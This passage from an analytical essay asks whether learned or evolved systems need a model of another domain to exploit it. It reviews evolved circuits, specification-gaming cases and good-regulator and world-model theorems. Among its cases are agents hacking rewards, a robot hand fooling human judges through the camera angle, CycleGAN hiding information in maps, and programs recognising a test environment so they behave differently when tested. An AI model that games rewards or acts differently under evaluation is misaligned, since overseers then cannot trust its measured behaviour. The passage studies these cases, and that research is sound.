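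Hand-designed circuits can show this sensitivity too. Whitley and colleagues designed a simple clockless oscillator by hand, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across four chips. A circuit that depends on its surroundings can still tolerate some changes to its parts. Layzell's NOT gate needed the oscilloscope, but its score barely changed when he replaced its transistors.

A circuit that used only the chip's documented logic would have worked equally well on any part of it. The loss of performance after a move therefore suggests that the circuit also used physical properties that differ from place to place. This fragility is a good reason not to put such a circuit in a product, at least without evolving it under more varied conditions, but it does not show that exploiting the coupling required a model.

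Blind search has solved the tone discrimination task more than once. The replication in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) produced a working discriminator on a different make of chip. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser version of the experiment, which used a physical material instead of a chip and tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Some of those attempts failed. These results don't show how often the solutions depend on something like Thompson's unconnected cells. It is also unknown how often the search produced radio circuits, since Bird and Layzell report only that there were "some".

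### Rewarded noise and short steps

One could also object that the radio resulted from the experimenters' own choices. Their formula gave points for amplitude, even if the output was noise, so it rewarded amplifiers. An amplifier needs an input signal, and the air was full of radio signals. On this view, the search did little more than find a solution that the formula and the surroundings already favored.

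Layzell and Thompson both put a good deal of knowledge about electronics into their scoring, but none of it was knowledge of the coupling. Layzell had to reward noise because the search had made no progress without it, and Thompson had to adjust the constants in his formula to keep useless circuits from winning. Nothing in Layzell's formula refers to radio waves or computers, and he had not expected either to contribute to the score. Under his formula, amplifying a signal raised the score, and the laboratory determined which signals were available. If a coupling can raise the score when neither the search nor the experimenters have a model of it, then exploiting it does not require a model.

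A more serious limitation is that all these circuits exploited simple physical links. Thompson's unconnected cells probably acted on their immediate neighbors, and the oscilloscope was already attached to the output. The radio signals came from farther away, but the computers were already emitting them and the board already had tracks that could receive them. The search only had to find the right connections, and the scoring rewarded amplification before there was any useful signal. The circuit could benefit without changing anything in the computers or in the minds of the people using them.

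The evolved circuits are therefore comparable to the chip-layout program's straight rows. They provide little evidence about deeper crossings between domains, such as the program's message to an engineer.

### What is left of the first premise

Layzell's NOT gate is a better counterexample to the strong form of the argument than the more famous circuits. The oscilloscope was connected only to display the output, but the gate stopped working when it was unplugged. Neither the genetic algorithm nor the two-transistor circuit contained a description of an oscilloscope. So if "represent" means having an explicit model, the first premise is false, and a system can exploit a link between domains without such a model.

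The 1,800 bits of Thompson's circuit were selected on real silicon, so they presumably carry some information about it, and a defender can argue that this amounts to an implicit model. That information is hard to recover from the bits. Thompson had the complete string and still needed experiments on the chip to discover that the unconnected cells mattered, and even then could only guess why. Much of the relevant information was in the chip. A circuit does not need a description of the silicon it is made of, because the silicon is there whenever the circuit runs. If the bits do count as a representation of the silicon, it was a small one, since it fitted into 1,800 bits along with everything else about the circuit, and the second premise would have little force in this case.

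These results can be explained without any representation of the coupling, provided that the circuit was in physical contact with it and that some of the changes the search tried altered the coupling's effect on the score. A model becomes more useful when conditions change. An engineer who understood why Thompson's circuit drifted with temperature might be able to correct the drift before a hot day, whereas the genetic algorithm could only start evolving again on the warm chip.

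## Reinforcement learners and adversarial networks that left their task

The evolved circuits were in physical contact with whatever they exploited, even when that was only a radio signal. Most learned systems train in software, where programmers wrote the rules and the closest equivalent to a stray radio signal is a bug. Their neural networks also have far more room for a model than the 1,800 bits of Thompson's circuit. The circuit result might therefore not carry over to learned systems, either because they find nothing outside their domain to exploit or because they exploit what they find only by modeling it.

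The 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues is the best current source of cases. It contains 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, 16 of them described for the first time by the researchers involved. In some, the system hacked its reward without leaving its domain. For example, agents fighting small battles in the computer game StarCraft II earned points for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the enemy off. The agents exploited a badly chosen measure, but shields and damage are both part of the battle the designers had in mind. In the cases below, the score depended on something the designers had left out.

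### Soldiers that walked off the battlefield

The same StarCraft benchmark also produced a clear crossing. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes 14 battles in which a separate learning agent controls each soldier on one side. The game's built-in AI, which human programmers wrote, controls the enemy. An agent sees only its surroundings, and at each step it can move in one of four directions, attack an enemy within range, stop or do nothing. By default the agents earn points for damage, kills and victory. In a sparser version they get +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

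Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's developers, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without the extra points. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Then they watched some battles and saw the agents running out of the "field of control", the area in which the learning software controlled the soldiers. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite competently. The developers stopped this by changing how the software handled the boundary.

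The agents' actions had gone beyond the battle to affect the software that decides who commands the soldiers. To do this, an agent only has to keep walking in the same direction. Untrained agents that move at random will sometimes do so by accident, and since they lose almost every battle they fight themselves, the occasional victory would stand out.

Nothing in an agent's observations indicates who is giving the orders, and the agents that left the battlefield may not have needed observations at all. On the same benchmark, *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity number, so they could learn only a schedule of actions. These agents did worse overall than agents with normal observations, but the two were indistinguishable on several maps, and the schedules failed completely on only four. The test covered agents that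 fought, and nobody ran it on the ones that left, but walking off the battlefield takes a much simpler schedule than winning a battle.

Samvelyan and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, had thought of a similar coupling. In StarCraft, an idle soldier under attack fires back automatically, so they switched this response off for the agents' soldiers to limit the built-in AI's influence. They had to deal with each coupling separately, like the experimenters who guarded their oscillators against mains hum but not against radio.

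### A move that crashed the other players

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an older case, from a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board, held by a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. One entry was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm. It took the board as input and produced the coordinates of its move through units with an exponential response, which allowed a huge range of values. If the total input to such a unit rises from 5 to 20, its output rises from about 148 to about 485 million.

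The search found that making an extremely distant move immediately won many games. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. With a single move, the network had exploited a coupling between the game and its opponents' computer memory. This coupling is strong but seldom triggered, like the imagined fault that overwrites a chess program's results file. A move ten squares away would have gained nothing, so the scores of nearer moves could not have guided the search to this one. The exponential units made the search much more likely to find a distant enough move by chance.

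The same collection describes a real case of damage to the files that determine the score. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution, was comparing each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in text files. Perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test then gave every candidate full marks. This is weaker evidence of exploitation than the tic-tac-toe player, because the deletion helped all candidates equally and gave the one responsible no selective advantage. The deletion may have been a single accident that the search never built on.

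### Hide-and-seek in a faulty physics engine

Box surfing, the best-known crossing by reinforcement learners, took longer to find. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated play area with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders scored +1 for each time step when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents could push themselves around, grab objects and lock them in place, but these actions earned no reward.

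Training was model-free and adjusted a policy together with a "critic", a second network that estimates future reward. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump into the forts, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage.

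But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. They then grabbed the box, rode it to the fort and jumped in. They could ride it because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground, and a box it is gripping moves with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building the fort.

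The seekers' strategy worked under the simulator's actual rules, but it would not have worked in the game the researchers had in mind, where a player needs footing to push. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had not expected it, and OpenAI, where most of them worked, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Dharna and colleagues also report that hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of play. Controllers trained inside a learned simulator exploit its errors in a similar way.

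Accounts differ on how common another exploit was. In early versions the play area had no edge, and hiders could pick up a wall or a box and run away behind it forever. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders would always win this way. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported at the time that it happened "in rare cases". The final version deducted 10 points for going too far outside an 18-meter square.

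Box surfing takes six actions, and an untrained agent would hardly ever perform all six by chance. The seekers did not have to, because they had learned to use ramps hundreds of millions of games earlier, and moving boxes was already part of the game. Box surfing also depends on only one thing outside the game the researchers intended, which is that the simulator doesn't check whether an agent is standing on the ground when it moves a box.

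Baker and colleagues tested what their agents remembered, but not whether the network represented the missing footing rule. In one test, an agent watched six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall, and the researchers used a small classifier to predict from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. Agents from the first phase of training, when they only ran and chased, did extremely well, but agents from later phases lost the ability. In a navigation test that required remembering a starting point, however, agents from the last phase did 20% better than agents from the first.

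During training, the critic could see the whole play area, including what walls hid from the agents. When the researchers limited the critic to what an agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond using ramps. But the critic, like Q-learning, predicts only reward.

### A robot hand in front of the camera

The chip-layout program's straight rows have a close real counterpart. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues recount, a robot hand had to learn to grasp an object. Human judges repeatedly watched two short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and the training system inferred a reward function from these choices. The judges saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

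This behavior crosses from handling objects into human eyesight. It requires the hand to be somewhere on the line between the camera and the object, and it relies on one failure outside the domain, the judge's misreading of depth. Reaching that position is much easier than closing the fingers around something. A clip where the hand happened to overlap the object on screen would look better than one where it was nowhere near, so the judges would have rewarded the behavior before the learner could do it reliably.

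The training system did contain some information about the judges, because its inferred reward function predicted their preferences. A defender of the costly-model argument could call that a model of people, though a very limited one. The judges couldn't distinguish holding the object from appearing to hold it, so the reward function could reproduce their choices without making that distinction. Dharna and colleagues describe the result as deceptive, but they report no evidence that the robot's policy represented a person or a line of sight. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

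### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of images, and it uses adversarial training. One network, F, turns aerial photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators push the results to look like real maps and real photographs. Training also penalizes any difference between an image and its copy after a round trip:

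‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The hope was that this penalty would make F preserve the content of the photograph in the features of the map, so that a building would become a building symbol. An ordinary map can't preserve all of it, however. It doesn't record the color of a roof or the position of every tree, so a great many photographs correspond to the same map.

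Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps to convert photographs to maps and back. The reconstructed photographs contained details that seemed to be missing from the maps. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as solid gray, yet the reconstructed photograph had every dot in place. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, a faint, fine-grained pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank.

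To find out where the information was, they added random noise z to the maps and measured how much the reconstructions changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖.

V reached nearly its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of three brightness levels out of 256, which nobody would notice. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also ruined the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little harm. Most of the information was therefore in faint, fine detail. Such detail has plenty of room for it, since a color image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values, and hiding one bit in each would store about 24 kilobytes.

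The networks had gone beyond the map as people read it and were using the exact values of its pixels. Counting the steps to this solution makes little sense, because gradient training can reach it gradually. If F leaves a slight trace of the photograph in the map and G responds to it slightly, the round-trip error falls a little, and the next update strengthens both effects. Chu and colleagues found signs of this joint strengthening. By making tiny changes to almost any map, they could force G to produce any photograph they chose, and the changes needed became smaller as training continued.

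Unlike the robot hand, this system was searched directly for information, and the researchers found it. They drew a tree into a photograph at two places, recorded how each tree changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. G then produced a photograph with both trees. F and G evidently shared a code, and in that sense each had an implicit model of how the other worked. But this did not require knowledge of the wider world. The gradient for F passed through G, so training could measure exactly how G would respond to any small change in the map. The code also lowered the training penalty, so narrow training favored it, contrary to the third premise.

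### Opponents that win by lying down

Adversarial training can also work without access to the other network's weights. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took simulated robots that other researchers had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. They kept each of these "victims" fixed and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long. The opponent received a reward only at the end of each game, based on whether it won or lost.

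In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested a runner that could not see the blocker, because they had replaced the blocker's position in its observations with a fixed value. This handicap hurt the runner against the normal blocker, to which it lost 78% of its games, but it won 99% against the blocker on the ground. The new blocker had therefore been winning through what the runner saw. Strange behavior alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the normal runner.

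So the blocker had gone from competing physically to exploiting how the runner processed its observations. As with Thompson's circuit, whether this counts as crossing a boundary depends on whose domain we mean. Gleave and colleagues were looking for such weaknesses, whereas the original designers of the victim networks had trained them to withstand opponents.

The mathematics of the setup shows why the blocker needed no separate model of the runner. In a two-player game, the next situation depends on the current situation s and both players' actions, through a rule T(s, a, b). If the runner never changes, its action b follows from s according to fixed probabilities. The blocker therefore faces a one-player problem with the rule

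T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the runner's policy.

For the blocker, the runner's weaknesses are part of how the environment responds to its actions. A model-free learner samples these responses, T′, by playing and doesn't need to store a model of them. The blocker's network may still have contained information about the runner. Gleave and colleagues examined the victims' networks, whose internal activity was highly unusual in games against the new opponents, but they didn't examine the opponents' networks.

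In sumo between humanoid robots, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. Kneeling worked very well against one victim, but it won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than the best ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, and Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an opponent with fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse a victim. When they retrained the runner against the blocker on the ground, that blocker's win rate fell to around 10%, but a new search found another blocker that lay down and tripped the runner.

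### No model needed, or nobody looked

In several of these cases, nobody looked for a model in the learned system, so the evidence doesn't show that it crossed boundaries without one. The hide-and-seek policy, for example, has 1.6 million parameters and could contain a good deal that its developers never thought to test for.

One way to judge whether a crossing between domains requires a model of the second domain is to ask what the simplest program that performed it would have to contain. For the tic-tac-toe player, that program always prints the same distant square, and for the StarCraft soldiers, it is "go north". Neither program includes anything about computer memory or the command of soldiers, so these crossings do not need a model of the second domain, even if the trained networks happened to have one. A program for the robot hand would need the object's position, which is part of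 the task, but could treat the fixed camera position as a constant. A program for box surfing would be longer but would still consist of instructions about ramps and boxes. The opponent on the ground is harder to judge, because nobody has reported whether one fixed posture would be enough or whether it has to keep responding to the runner.

In an experiment described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. When the researchers examined the best networks, they found that some had hardly any connections and did not use most of their sensory inputs. The experimenters had always presented food and poison in alternation, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded, and its only representation of the schedule was a rule for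 switching between two states.

Another case in the collection did require some information about the other domain, at least at first. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that had sped up. The programs evolved to recognize the test environment's inputs and stop copying there, which required carrying some trace of those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test. This second method required no information about which environment they were in.

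Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt to train a robot controller with PAIRED, a method in which an adversary makes a task harder or easier for two learners and scores well when one of them, its ally, does much better than the other. The adversary was supposed to disturb both learners in the same way, but it applied noticeably stronger forces to the one that wasn't its ally. The researchers never fully determined how it told the two apart. It may have recognized them by the situations they tended to get into, which would be a small implicit model of each.

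Two studies of repeated games in Dharna and colleagues come close to comparing learners with and without a model, which would test the weak form. Agents trained with LOLA had an explicit model of how their opponent learned and arrived at tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then retaliates. Agents trained with its successor, M-FOS, had no such model but still found ways to shape their opponent's learning, including a form of extortion that theorists had described only about a decade earlier. Evidently, a learner does not need an explicit model of another learner to influence it. However, both methods were designed for that purpose, so neither crossed a boundary between domains, and they differ in too many ways to show how much a model helps.

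### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

Neither collection of anecdotes includes a count of uneventful runs, so the twenty-six cases can't show how often training runs leave their domain. The rate could be one in fifty or one in a million. The organizers of *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* called for stories on researchers' mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and printed 32, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues also selected accounts because they were surprising.

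This objection does not weaken the case against the strong form, but it is a serious problem for using the collections against the weak form. Surprising cases are also a poor guide to what is typical, since a researcher is more likely to remember a soldier that walked off the battlefield than one that exploited a rounding error.

There is also a bias toward undercounting these cases. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, researchers usually treat such behavior as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish nothing about it. Other cases go unnoticed. The StarCraft agents' rewards looked like normal progress until somebody watched a battle, and the signal in CycleGAN's maps was invisible to the eye. A run that turns up no exploit doesn't show that none exists. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent in the dungeon game NetHack, which had to reach a character called the Oracle,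 learned to eat a mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one beside the agent looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without discovering this.

The experimental papers are more useful here than the collections because they include some of the failures. Chu and colleagues saw hidden information with nearly every photograph, and with other sets of images, so this crossing between domains was CycleGAN's normal result. Gleave and colleagues reported results for every victim, including those their method could not beat. Baker and colleagues varied how much the hide-and-seek environment changed from game to game, and reported results for seven settings. In three settings, all with walls, training went through all six stages, including box surfing. In the four without walls,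 training stopped at the second or fourth stage and the seekers never surfed, although the flaw in the physics was presumably present in all seven.

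## Whether success shows that a system has a model

So far, the case that a system can cross a boundary without a model has rested on how little its program needs to contain. For the StarCraft soldiers, "go north" is enough. A defender of the costly-model argument can reply that this view of models is too narrow. If a system reliably benefits from a coupling, its behavior must fit that coupling, and behavior that fits closely enough could itself count as a model. Several theorems seem to support this reply, but the meaning of "model" differs greatly between them. To keep the first two premises, the defender needs a single sense of "model" in which exploiting a coupling requires a model and that model is costly.

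### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that building a good controller requires building a model, and that the brain, as a controller for survival, must form models too. In their setup, S is what happens in the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, determined by a fixed rule, Z = ψ(R, S). In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the bird's flight and the gun, R is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

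A regulator succeeds, by their definition, if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the outcomes, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. It doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. A thermostat that always heated the room to 350 °F would be perfect by this measure. The blog essay *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* takes this example from an earlier primer.

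The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state of the system, sometimes takes an action that leads to z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is already more common makes the distribution of outcomes less even, which lowers its entropy. So a regulator that has reached the lowest possible entropy never mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state. The blog essay gives an example with three equally likely states. The regulator always produces z₁ in two of them and tosses a coin between z₁ and z₃ in the third, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it always produced z₁ in the third state too, the entropy would be zero.

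An optimal regulator may choose at random between two actions that have the same outcome, which Conant and Ashby call unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so its actions are a function of the state, R = h(S), and this is all they mean by calling it a model.

This claim is much weaker than the title suggests. The proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. The function h can also be constant, so if walking north were the best response to every situation, "go north" would count as a model of the battle. Conant and Ashby concede that unnecessarily complex optimal regulators are not models. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) explains that Conant and Ashby showed only that the simplest optimal regulator is equivalent in behavior to one that first reconstructs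 the system's state and then acts on it. The regulator need not reconstruct anything itself.

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarizes. A controller that robustly cancels a given class of disturbances in a linear system must contain a working copy of the process that generates them. There is no equally general result for nonlinear systems, which include neural networks and Thompson's evolved circuit.

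Ruffini proposes a weaker sense of "model" that applies to any computable system. In this sense, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest program that describes the world. Ruffini proves that the more a regulator simplifies the world's output, the less probable any particular pairing of world and regulator becomes, unless the two share information. The probabilities come from a prior that favors short programs, so an individual regulator can be an exception. The length of the regulator's description also limits how much information the two can share. The chip-layout program's tendency to put blocks in straight rows could share no more information with the engineers' taste than ten weights can hold.

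### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) change what counts as a model and prove a version of the theorem that covers these machines.

In their setup, the agent has an internal state x, which determines its action. The environment has a state y, responds to the action and sends back a sensor reading, which updates x. Everything is deterministic. An observer decides which combinations of x and y count as success, and these form the "good set". The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set K of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute beliefs to the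 agent. In state x, it believes that the environment is in one of the states that K allows alongside x:

B(x) = { y : (x, y) is in K }.

In a hypothetical example, a thermostat controls a heater in a room that warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when a sensor signals "hot", at 22 degrees or more, and on when the sensor signals "cold", at 20 degrees or less. If the heater starts on at 20 degrees, the temperature repeats the cycle 20, 21, 22, 21 forever. The set K therefore has four members: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. An observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees when the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off.

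The thermostat stores only the position of a switch, yet these beliefs are true and change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 20 or 21 degrees with the heater on would expect 21 or 22 at the next step. If a "hot" signal then came, they would conclude that it was 22, and otherwise that it was 21. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as holding beliefs that update consistently and always imply success.

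The model depends partly on the observer, who chooses what counts as success and which set K to use. Another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same machine, but the machine's behavior has to support any such interpretation.

The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so under the theorem it has a single, unchanging belief about the door it is holding. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and determine what the detective does next. They place many systems of interest between these extremes, and Thompson's tone discriminator probably belongs there. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that designers should always begin by building a model.

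So the defender's reply is correct in this sense, at least for deterministic systems that never fail. The theorem doesn't directly cover an opponent that usually wins by lying down. But the reply doesn't support the costly-model argument, because the doorstop has its model without using any memory.

### When memory has to hold a model

Wentworth identifies four conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator has to make optimal decisions. Its information arrives in two parts, and it must remember the first part until the second arrives. Storing information uses resources, so it should store as little as possible. Finally, it can face many different problems, depending on the second part.

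Suppose a courier sees a list of possible street closures in the morning and gets an address in the afternoon. If the address could be anywhere in the city, the courier needs to write down everything the list reveals about which streets are open, but if the address is always the same, a note of one route is enough. Wentworth proves that under the four conditions, the information the regulator stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, given what the regulator saw first.

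The need to save memory keeps models out in the costly-model argument, but in Wentworth's theorem it removes everything except the model, provided that the later problems are varied enough. A system with a single narrow task could meet the theorem's conditions if the task presented it with many different problems. But its model would need to cover only what those problems depend on, which may not include anything outside the domain.

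### General agents and their goals

In the strongest result on the defender's side, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the world. For such agents, this rules out a view they cite from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model, so that intelligent behavior can come from interacting with the world without representing it. The evolved circuits fit Brooks's view well.

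Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and chooses among at least two actions. P_ss′(a), or P for short, is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can reach every state from every other. A *world model* is a set of estimates of all these probabilities with limited error.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. An investigator can chain these goals, so that the agent has to achieve them in order, and can join chains with "or". The *depth* n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest chain. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it needs to weigh the chance that the repair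 will fail against the chance of finding an engineer.

Real agents are not perfect, so the theorem allows a *failure rate* δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves some goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random, but it assumes nothing else about the agent's training or internal structure.

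Theorem 1 states that, for any n above 1, the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimates improve as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. For example, a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 901 gives the same bound as a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101.

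### How choices reveal a probability

The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can push a stuck door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each push and then swings shut. An investigator gives it two options. It can press a red button and succeed if the door opens at most k times in ten pushes, or press a green button and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't change how likely the door is to open, so its only real decision is which button to press.

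When k is 2, the red option succeeds with probability 0.38 and the green one with probability 0.62, so a perfect robot presses green. When k is 3, red succeeds with probability 0.65, so the robot presses red. The investigator can infer from this switch that the median number of openings in ten pushes is 3, and therefore that P is about 0.3, without looking inside the robot or touching the door.

An imperfect robot may switch at a different point. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could already press red when k is 2, because 0.38 is just over 60% of 0.62. But it can't switch far from the median without breaking its guarantee. Richens and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that with m pushes the switch must come within √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the expected number of openings, mP. Dividing by m gives the error in P̂. The chain has two links for each push, one for reaching the door and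 pushing it and one for the result, plus one link for the first button. Its depth is therefore 2m + 1, and substituting this gives the bound in the theorem.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the method worked even where the theorem's assumptions did not hold. However, the researchers had built an explicit model into these agents. The method had no access to that model, but the experiment shows only that the method can recover an existing model, not that an agent trained without one would develop one.

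### Why a rare coupling can escape the guarantee

The bound is much less informative about rare transitions. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 for all goals up to depth 101, the formula becomes √(2P(1 − P)/90). The error is at most about 0.075 for a transition with a probability of 0.5, and at most about 0.005 for one with a probability of 0.001. The second limit is almost five times the probability itself, so even an estimate of zero would be well within the bound.

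The questions in the proof show why. A goal of depth 101 allows fifty pushes. A door that opens once in a thousand pushes will stay shut for all fifty about 95% of the time, so red is the better choice for every value of k. A robot that thought the door could never open would therefore give the same answers as one that knew the true probability. To guarantee an error of no more than half that probability, the robot would have to handle goals of depth about 8,900. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the depth would be nearly nine million.

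The bound limits the error, so an agent may know more than the bound guarantees. But Richens and colleagues agree that, at any finite depth, there can be improbable transitions an agent doesn't have to learn. Many couplings are such transitions. For example, a very capable agent might have no information about the imagined fault that overwrites a chess program's results file.

The theorem is also hard to apply to couplings because someone has to decide what the states are. If the states include only the designer's domain, a coupling to something outside it can make the probabilities shift for no visible reason, as opening the heavy door did in Simon's building. This violates the theorem's assumption that the probabilities never change. If the states include the outside variable, the theorem requires the agent to be competent at goals that involve it, which is a strong assumption about a system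 whose designer left that variable out.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) observes that general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks, so it considers guarantees for one transition at a time, using goals that isolate that transition. This approach is more realistic, and it makes it easier to see how an agent could have an excellent model of its domain but no model of a coupling at the domain's edge.

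### Randomized agents and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though with some loss of precision.

A randomized agent has an easy way to avoid learning about the door, which is to toss a coin between the buttons. Whatever k is, this achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and it reveals nothing. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below one half. With m pushes, the error is at most

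√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For fifty pushes and a δ of 0.1, this gives an error of about 0.12 for a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.075 before. For a probability of 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.037, which is 37 times the probability.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is, because the goals in the proof require almost no skill. An agent that moves at random will eventually push the door ten times, and the number of openings then determines whether it has succeeded, though it may never find out. It only has to choose the right button at the start, and for that it needs the odds. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent were also under pressure to be quick.

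It also depends on stating the goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the probabilities. The StarCraft soldiers are closer to this case, because their training included no goals about who was giving the orders.

Cifuentes also shows that the questions can be much simpler. Suppose red now wins if the door opens on the next push, and green wins if it stays shut for the next j pushes. Green's chance is 0.34 for three pushes and 0.24 for four, so a perfect robot switches from green to red at four. That switch alone shows that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318. An agent can therefore be less general than Richens and colleagues assumed and still have a model. The probability of a rare event is still hard to estimate this way. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, j would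 have to reach about 6,900 before the robot switched.

### One step or one goal

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that this limit comes from short-sighted agents rather than from a weakness in the proof. They consider a *myopic* agent, which has to achieve its goal immediately after its first action, and prove that even perfect performance at all such goals reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. The agent needs to know only which action is best. For example, if two levers light a lamp with the same probability, pulling either one is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%.

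A single longer-term goal is not enough either. A robot whose only goal is to get through the door will keep pushing it whether it opens 30% or 90% of the time, so no method could recover the probability from its behavior. The proof works by changing the goal and observing how the system's choice changes, which can't be done if the system has one fixed goal.

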